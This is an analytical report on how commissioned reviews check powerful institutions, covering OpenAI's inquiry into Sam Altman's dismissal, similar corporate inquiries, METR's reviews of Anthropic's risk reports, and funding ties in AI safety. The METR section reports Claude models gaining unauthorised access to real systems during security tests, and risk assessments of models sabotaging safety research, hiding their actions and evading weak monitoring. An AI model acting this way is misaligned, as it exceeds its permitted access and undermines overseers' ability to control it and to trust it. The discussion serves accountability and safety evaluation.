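In this example, the bank earns $8 million more if the deal closes, and the second adviser in the 2009 proposal earns $8 million more if it doesn't. As Buffett intended, this creates an advocate against the deal. The second adviser's opposition would be as predictable as the bank's approval, so the board would have to judge the deal by their arguments.

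A takeover suits this approach because much of the case can be checked. An opponent with access to the same forecasts could show the board that the price makes sense only if growth is 4%, and that the target company has never grown faster than 2%. Unlike an ordinary devil's advocate, the opponent also has a reason to look for such flaws, because of the fee. A reviewer on a flat fee has no direct stake in the answer, but has little reason to work hard and may hope for future business from chief executives who like takeovers.

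The second adviser would collect the fee if a regulator blocked the deal or a rival bid more, even if the advice had been worthless, and would also profit from exaggerating the risks. The 2019 version leaves directors to pick the winner, so it helps only if they are willing to rule against the chief executive. Neither version pays anyone for being right, which would be difficult because nobody finds out how a rejected takeover would have gone.

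Nemeth's experiments also suggest that directors who know the second adviser is paid to object may think up more reasons to go ahead. I still expect most boards would decide better with such an adviser in the room, because an argument about growth rates doesn't depend on the speaker's motives. But advisers resisted Buffett's 2019 idea, according to Orol (2020) in *Advisers Push Back on Buffett's M&A Ideas*. Chief executives also have little reason to want it. Buffett wrote that he had never seen one who craved an acquisition bring in "an informed and articulate critic" to oppose it, and he included himself among the guilty.

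## OpenAI's commissioned review of Sam Altman's dismissal, and similar inquiries

Buffett's rival advisers would at least argue in front of the people who had to decide. A board investigating its own chief executive usually hires a law firm that reports in private, and everyone else learns only what the board chooses to release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did this after its board fired chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. The company took him back four days later.

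The law firm WilmerHale examined past events rather than attacking a plan. But OpenAI's strategy for developing AI safely relied on a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive if it stopped trusting him, and the firing was the first serious test of that arrangement. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted for the firing, later testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. It worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). WilmerHale therefore reviewed whether the directors had good reason to think that Altman was misleading them.

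### How the review came about

The board said publicly that Altman was not "consistently candid" with it, but gave almost no further explanation. Ronan Farrow, who investigated the episode for *The New Yorker*, described what followed in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. The directors hardly took calls, following what some of them now call bad legal advice, and even Satya Nadella, the CEO of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, could not find out what had happened. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors campaigned for Altman's return.

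Under the settlement, McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever left the board. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the firing and then changed his mind. According to Farrow, the departing directors made an outside investigation a condition of leaving. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to fire Altman, stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

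Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and picked two WilmerHale partners, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported on December 8. According to Farrow, Taylor and Summers also oversaw the work. The directors who had demanded the inquiry took part in it only as witnesses.

There was a good reason to leave D'Angelo out, because he was also a witness, and Taylor and Summers were the only other board members. But both owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and Farrow says Altman had helped to install them. A finding that the old board had been right would have called that deal into question, so the review's sponsors had a stake in its outcome, though this doesn't show that either man pressured the lawyers.

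### What OpenAI published in March 2024

On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published a summary. WilmerHale had read more than 30,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews and briefed a special committee of the board several times. The committee wrote that it had given the firm the resources and authority for a comprehensive review. OpenAI did not publish the terms of reference.

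Some of the findings were unfavourable to Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It found that the directors had believed firing him would ease management problems and had not expected to destabilise the company. It also found that they had acted too quickly, without warning important people, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the board, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

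WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Both halves of that finding are easy to accept because neither establishes much. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive for any lawful reason, including plain dislike, so it would have been surprising if this one had exceeded its discretion. "Mandate" is a very high bar, since it is hard to think of conduct short of a serious crime that leaves directors no choice. The finding leaves open the question most people had, which was whether Altman had misled the board badly enough that sensible directors would have wanted someone else.

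Suppose an outsider thought there was a 30% chance that he had. Suppose also that a law firm would find that removal was not mandatory in 90% of such cases and in 99% of cases where the conduct was less serious. All three figures are invented. After reading the finding, the outsider should lower the estimate from 30% to 28%.

The special committee recommended that the board endorse Altman's return, and the board expressed its "full confidence" in him and in Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In the material OpenAI published, WilmerHale did not say that Altman should run the company. Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI elected three other directors the same day, too late for any of them to supervise the review.

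Alex Heath of The Verge, whom Nieman Lab (2024) quoted, called the summary "frustratingly light on details". In particular, it leaves these questions open:

- Which of Altman's statements did the old directors think were false, and did WilmerHale agree with them?
- What was the conduct that did not mandate removal, and what standard did the lawyers apply to it?
- Did Altman mislead anyone about safety procedures, whether or not that was the reason for the firing?
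- What had senior executives told the board about him, and did WilmerHale find their complaints credible?
- Did witnesses who still worked for him have any protection?

Taylor and Summers described the findings more broadly than the published summary supports. In May 2024 they replied to an article in *The Economist* in which Toner and McCauley had criticised OpenAI's governance. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. But the published finding was about why the old board dismissed him. Directors can fire someone for lying to them without determining whether the lie put anyone in danger, and the lie may still have been about safety.

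### What *The New Yorker* found

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a long investigation by Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* It drew on memos by Sutskever and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic. Tech Brew reported that one of Sutskever's memos begins with a list of patterns in Altman's behaviour, with "Lying" as the first item.

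The main discovery about the review was that WilmerHale never wrote a report. Farrow told The Verge that the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings, which surprised many legal experts and shocked people at OpenAI. He contrasted the review with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced published reports hundreds of pages long. The comparison is a little unfair, because both companies had gone bankrupt by the time those reports came out and had much less to lose from publication than a growing company that wanted to keep its chief executive.

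It is also unclear who heard the briefings. Altman told the reporters he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received one. A person with direct knowledge called that a lie. Farrow thought the statement was untrue but said Altman might have been misinformed, and that some directors felt the briefing should have happened. If some directors were not briefed, they may have been overseeing Altman with little more information than the public had. An oral report also depends on the memory of those who heard it, and Summers left the board in November 2025.

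Complaints about scope and anonymity came earlier. *An OA update*, a forum discussion from the last weeks of the review, includes a commenter's second-hand report that the lawyers were looking narrowly at the firing and were not offering witnesses confidentiality. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm also examined management and governance issues that it had identified itself, which partly contradicts the first complaint. The second is plausible but may not mean much, because American lawyers who conduct internal investigations routinely warn employees that they represent the company and that the company may disclose what employees tell them. Still, someone with a complaint about a chief executive who had just defeated his board would have had good reason to say less after hearing that warning.

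WilmerHale declined to comment when Bloomberg Law asked about the review in December 2023. In conversations with Farrow, Altman attributed the behaviour behind the wider criticism to a wish to please people and avoid conflict, admitted that it had caused problems, and said he had at least partly moved past it.

Farrow and Marantz found no single act that explained the firing. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz described small patterns that accumulated until they persuaded Sutskever and others. A review that asks whether conduct mandates removal is likely to handle that kind of case badly, because each incident can look forgivable. Such a case is also very hard to summarise in 800 words, which partly excuses OpenAI. But readers most need the details when a case depends on the number and variety of incidents.

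### What witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company, Altman and Brockman for abandoning its charitable mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. Taylor, Sutskever and Brockman were among the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Most of the reported testimony was about the events that WilmerHale had examined, and it included much that OpenAI had left out of its summary.

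McCauley testified that the board was concerned about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" rather than one decisive act. Toner also said she had learned about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Swift (2026) reported that one witness spoke of "a toxic culture of lying". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman about this, Altman said he had not heard the testimony, according to Futurism.

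WilmerHale had almost certainly heard much of this already. Toner and McCauley said in a March 2024 statement that they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. OpenAI's summary included none of the details. Toner gave some of them on a 2024 podcast, as Robertson and Lopatto noted, and *The New Yorker* published more a month before she and McCauley testified.

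One allegation at the trial undermines the summary's division between trust and safety. Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be harmless. His opinion deserves less weight because Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour and he was assuming that Molo's facts were true. But if they were true, the directors would have had complaints about both honesty and safety from the same incident, and OpenAI's summary would have included only the complaint about honesty.

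The court never decided whether Altman had been honest, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors took less than two hours to reach that finding on May 18, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal. A trial has advantages over a commissioned review, since witnesses testify under oath and the other side can cross-examine them in public, but the parties choose which questions it addresses.

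### Good reasons to keep a review secret

Companies have a strong legal reason not to publish their lawyers' reports. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for legal advice. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that this can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers in an internal investigation. A company that publishes the report may lose the protection for the interviews behind it, and its opponents can then use them in court. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that publicity is generally not in a company's interest. OpenAI faced this risk because Musk had filed his first lawsuit against it eight days before the summary came out.

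Witnesses also need protection. Only a handful of people dealt with both Altman and the board, so colleagues could have identified an unnamed source from the details. Altman, too, was entitled to some protection from accusations that the lawyers had investigated and could not confirm.

These are good arguments against publishing everything, but they don't explain as well why nobody wrote a report. A confidential written report to the board is normally privileged too. Keeping the findings oral mainly guards against leaks, and against a court later ruling that the privilege does not apply. It also leaves future directors and shareholders with fewer records to request. Farrow pointed out that shareholders of a Delaware company can demand some of its internal records, which would matter if OpenAI sold shares to the public.

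Privilege also protects communications, not the underlying facts. With care, OpenAI could have listed the statements that the old board considered false, given Altman's answer to each, and published the questions it asked WilmerHale, without releasing any interviews. Its lawyers might have advised against even that while Musk was suing. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, warned in December 2023 that secrecy would make OpenAI look as if it had something to hide.

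### How a sound review can serve mainly to reassure

Before the investigation had produced any findings, Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law that it "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. He did not mean that the lawyers would do a poor job, and good work would make the investigation more effective at restoring that confidence.

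Even if WilmerHale was thorough and every sentence in the summary is true, OpenAI gained credibility from the review that it could not have produced by itself. Someone who reads in the announcement that a famous firm studied 30,000 documents, and then that the board has full confidence in Altman, will naturally assume that the review justified the confidence. But the firm's thoroughness supports only the firm's findings, which were narrow. The confidence was the directors' own judgment, and they published no evidence for it.

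OpenAI had already rehired Altman when it hired the lawyers, and a second dismissal would probably have set off the same revolt. Only a very serious finding could have led the board to remove him again, which is roughly the standard that "mandate removal" expresses. The outcome was less predetermined on smaller matters. Altman stayed off the board until the review ended, and OpenAI then tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The review therefore looks largely for show on whether Altman should stay, but like a routine corporate review on the rest.

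Directors, staff and investors may have been sincerely reassured by the review, but it does harm if people later rely on it as evidence of something it did not establish. Farrow reported that some investors who fought for Altman's return now think they should have worried more, and would have if they had known the full allegations. A fuller account in March 2024 would have come after that fight but could still have informed their later investments.

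### Four comparable inquiries

In 2017, Uber went further than OpenAI later did. After a former engineer, Susan Fowler, wrote publicly about sexual harassment there, the company hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his firm Covington & Burling. Two early investors objected that Holder was too close to Uber, for which he had already lobbied regulators. But his team interviewed more than 200 people, and its first recommendation was to take some responsibilities away from the chief executive, Travis Kalanick. The board adopted all the recommendations and published them in June. Kalanick resigned a week later, although the immediate cause was a demand from major investors.

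Uber published the recommended remedies but not the findings. The remedies included limiting alcohol at work events and dropping "toe-stepping" from the company's list of values, which suggest that both had caused problems. OpenAI's new hotline supports a similar but much weaker inference.

Google published the least. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a review. In February 2021 the company told staff that the review was over and announced new procedures for handling sensitive departures, but it kept the findings private. Because Google was also judging its own conduct, the review could not settle what had happened for anyone outside the company.

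The inquiry by the law firm Mintz was closer to WilmerHale's. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several organisations in the effective altruism movement, commissioned it after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and had funded AI safety work. A year later Effective Ventures reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud, but it did not release the report. Many people in the movement had instead wanted to know why its leaders had trusted Bankman-Fried after former colleagues warned them about him. It was reasonable for a charity's lawyers to first investigate who knew about the fraud, because that matters most to prosecutors and creditors. But a finding that people did not know about it is weak evidence about their judgment, just as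 WilmerHale's finding that Altman's removal was not mandatory is weak evidence about whether it was wise.

| Inquiry | Main question | Who controlled it | What the organisation published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | Harassment and workplace culture | The board | Full recommendations, no findings |
| Google, 2020–21 | How Gebru came to leave | Google's management | Changes in procedure |
| Effective Ventures, 2022–23 | Its dealings with FTX | The charities under review | A short statement of the conclusion |
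| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Altman's dismissal | Two new directors | A summary of about 800 words |
| OpenAI safety committee, 2024 | The company's safety processes | Directors, at first including Altman | Recommendations |

OpenAI set up the last of these, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024, less than three months after WilmerHale finished. The committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards and report to the full board. Altman was one of its four directors, so he was helping to assess processes he ran and would then receive the assessment. His membership removed most of the committee's value as a check, although including the chief executive can make it easier to get things done. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, since Altman left the committee in September and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee also gained the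 power to delay model releases.

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies, they wrote that they had followed the company's norms and that their colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

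The committee is better placed to investigate these firings than Taylor and Summers were to investigate Altman's, because Altman no longer sits on it and its members do not owe their seats to the disputed decision. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An inquiry by the committee would not change that unless OpenAI agreed in advance to release the findings.

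## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) publish their findings about the company without its approval. METR is a small nonprofit that measures what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. It had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, on terms that gave the company more control over what was published.

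### What Anthropic claims and why it wants a reviewer

A risk report is an AI company's written case that its models pose an acceptable level of danger. Anthropic released its first in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later have under its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's Claude models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. The report listed nine routes to such an outcome, including sabotage of safety research and interference with government decisions. It also argued that the main model, Claude Opus 4, was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it had done on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

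Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight main claims. One is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, an obvious claim for outsiders to challenge. Anthropic also published Claude's review of the assessment, which is hardly independent because Claude is the subject of the assessment.

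Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants outside reviewers. It cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it. The company also gains credibility, as OpenAI did from WilmerHale's review, so the terms of a review matter a great deal.

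### The first review, 2025

Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer and wrote the argument that METR reviewed. On August 20, 2025, it sent METR a draft marked to show which passages it planned to withhold from the public. Soon afterwards it sent a parallel review by one of its own teams. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers could question staff in a shared chat channel. They also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that it had told them everything they needed to know about the model's abilities.

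METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let the reviewers contact them and other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a very weak test. It also could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into the model.

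The written questions were more productive. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The report and METR's review went through several drafts, and METR's objections fell from six significant and 17 minor ones to three significant and nine minor ones.

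METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but thought the company was overconfident about how far its tests could rule out hidden misalignment. The review called the risk of sabotage both "low" and "very low" and gave no probability for either, so it is hard to say how closely they agreed. METR also judged the redactions reasonable. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication. The reviewers understood, informally, that the check was meant to prevent leaks and not to approve their conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing in the review.

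### Harsher reviews in 2026

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and disagreed mainly with Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. For this review, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and poorly framed to reveal much, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the company's evidence alone. An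 updated version of the review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the company had not adequately supported its case.

METR also negotiated better terms for a joint study of four AI companies that spring. None of the companies had the right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, although METR warned that the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

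METR's next review of Anthropic was on weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August risk report and called their effort "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved some of their methods, but changed none of their conclusions.

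### The October 2026 verdict

Anthropic had already raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reported that it did so because of recent cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 20, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Some of the examples Anthropic had withheld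 from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These judgments are compatible, just as an inspector can agree that a bridge is safe because only cyclists use it and still find the engineer's calculations inadequate. The inspector's approval would no longer apply once lorries started to cross. Similarly, a safety case that depends on a model's limited capabilities has to be made again for each stronger model. Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the best model the company had previously described.

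The finding about monitoring is the most informative part of the review for outsiders, who can't examine the withheld examples. METR saw more than the public did and came away less reassured. Anthropic could have vetoed the sentence reporting this, and a reviewer hoping to be invited back had some reason to leave it out, so it deserves more weight than the agreement that risk was low.

### What the reviews have changed

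It is too soon to trace any change at Anthropic to METR's October review. The company announced better access for METR on October 15, five days before the review came out, so it was not responding to the published criticism. It did have the right to see the review in advance, though, and may have known about the criticism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give outside evaluators this kind of access.

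On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three of the security incidents after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident themselves, but they might have overlooked it for much longer if they had not been preparing for METR's questions.

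*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) described changes the company had made in the month after the first disclosures and its plan for METR to review the incidents independently. The incidents alone were enough to prompt those changes, so METR's influence is unclear.

### More access, more redaction

Under the October arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies.

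METR published its first results under high access on November 5. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from the automation of AI research. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models in use on July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had set the threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI sped up the work, and had reported in August that it had not been met.

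In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evaluators added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

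| Terms | October 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Misalignment | Automated AI research |
| Material METR saw | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Internal risk report only | Private risk report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Check before publication | Veto and redaction | Redaction |
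| How it used that power | No changes | No redactions | Removed most of the key evidence from the companion study |
| METR's conclusion | Risk low | Risk low, report "far from adequate" | Risk low, warning threshold plausibly crossed |

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a commercial reason and may also be a safety reason, and outsiders have no good way to tell which one led to a particular redaction. METR's deeper access has probably improved its judgments, but readers can check less of the reasoning behind them. They have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself says reasonable people could read differently.

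### Whether METR is captured

METR's published criticism is good evidence against simple capture. A reviewer that cleared whatever Anthropic gave it would not have written that the company miscounted a survey, argued inadequately or may have missed its own warning threshold. The criticism also became sharper over time, whereas growing dependence on Anthropic would probably have softened it.

However, METR has supported the company's overall conclusion in each of these disputes. METR may have agreed because the risk was low, and in May it had its own test results to support that view, but readers learn little from the agreement alone.

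*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and some of its staff have close personal ties to people at those companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside banks. Gyges objects that these examiners work for a government and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice".

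Gyges wrote this in September, and METR has not been especially nice to Anthropic since. The point about removal still holds, because the test of the arrangement will be a finding that harms Anthropic much more than embarrassment would. Under the company's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but a team that works in its offices by its permission depends on it for access. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A legal right of access would answer much of Gyges's objection.

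Anthropic also controls what the reviews are about. METR mostly assesses Anthropic's claims about models the company is already using. It can also say that an argument is weak or that a danger is missing from the list, and in 2025 it assessed whether the nine routes were enough to cover sabotage. The October review appeared about three months after the date it assessed, too late to affect whether the company used those models in July.

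The consequences of a bad review are also unclear. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, complained that the current Responsible Scaling Policy drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, a finding that the evidence is "far from adequate" has no automatic consequence. The reviews are still not theatre, because Anthropic has revised its reports after METR's questions and could still strengthen its monitoring. If later reviewers find the same weakness and Anthropic has done little about it, the reviews will be better described as disregarded.

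### The strategy that METR has not reviewed

These reviews all assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are, not whether Anthropic should be building such models. The company's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is to raise the industry's standards by showing that developers can build powerful AI responsibly. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei argued that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. Anthropic makes a related case in its August report, in a section (listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*) on the benefits of its operating as a frontier company. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, not that one.

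The difference matters because the strategy's effect depends largely on how other companies respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's models add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If Anthropic's example leads rivals to take precautions that cut their contribution by 0.3 points, total risk falls by 0.2 points. If competition from Anthropic makes them hurry and adds 0.3 points, total risk rises by 0.4. A review of Anthropic's models can help estimate only the first figure, the 0.1 points. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research comes closer to assessing the strategy because it measures one possible harm, but it does not weigh that harm against the benefits.

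So far, most of the strategy's critics have been uninvited. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that leaders who think superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, but build them because they believe they can't stop the race, have a duty to do everything they can to change those circumstances. So8res admits to having no confident answer about whether it is moral to build such a technology more safely than one's competitors. Amodei replied to Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for a California AI safety law and its strong safeguards against biological misuse. The list is evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show how rivals would have behaved if Anthropic had stayed behind the frontier.

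A commissioned red team could at least examine whether rivals adopted Anthropic's safety measures, how soon they did so, and whether they released their own models earlier in response to Anthropic's. Much of that evidence is public, so the team would need far less access than METR has. It would still need Anthropic's leaders to say beforehand what result would persuade them to change course.

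## Money and social ties between AI safety's critics and those they criticise

Anyone who wanted to commission a red team on Anthropic's strategy would probably ask Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, to pay for it. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic. Ties like these mean that many of the people best able to find fault with AI safety strategy depend on donors and employers who have a stake in it, which is the usual condition for capture. The ties don't show that anyone has held back a criticism.

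### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly advises the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year.

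The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, also gives figures for other funders. Some are guesses, and some money may be counted twice. The figures exclude government funding and the AI companies' own research budgets.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
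| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Others on the list | $29 million | $50 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

Coefficient Giving's share is falling, but partly because of a new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving also influences other donors' money, and its staff expect to advise dozens of them this year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a lower estimate of Coefficient Giving's share, 30 to 40% of all tracked funding since 2017, but its totals for the organisation's past grants are inconsistent.

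Coefficient Giving conceded in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. For example, Coefficient Giving had been slow to notice that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some. Good Ventures also turned down some projects that its advisers thought outstanding. Many of the best grantees wanted only a minority of their money from any one source.

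Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models that might resist it, shows how vulnerable a grantee can be to changes in funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports, citing tax filings, that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The filings don't explain the fall, which may reflect only the timing of grants. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

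### Anthropic's shareholders as donors

Much more money may soon come from Anthropic. The company went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest IPO ever. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The company has promised 5% of its shares to a new "public benefit fund", according to Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026). Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that the company's accounts already showed a large non-cash charitable expense before the IPO.

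*Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites an estimate of $37.8 billion for the founders' pledges, based on a valuation from before the sale. The pledges are not legally binding and name no recipients, and most of the money may go to other causes. But if the founders gave 1% of that sum to AI safety each year, they would provide about $378 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

Moskovitz's position is awkward because he has a stake in Anthropic but has warned publicly that the company, and AI in general, is moving too fast for society to control. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes *The New York Times* as reporting that his stake was probably worth billions and that he had once been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. He said he and Tuna had invested to promote safety.

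Some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, which stops them profiting personally. But a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has less to give away if the price falls. Donors who made their money by building AI carefully may also sincerely prefer research on making AI safe to a campaign to stop building it.

### Jobs, marriages and investments

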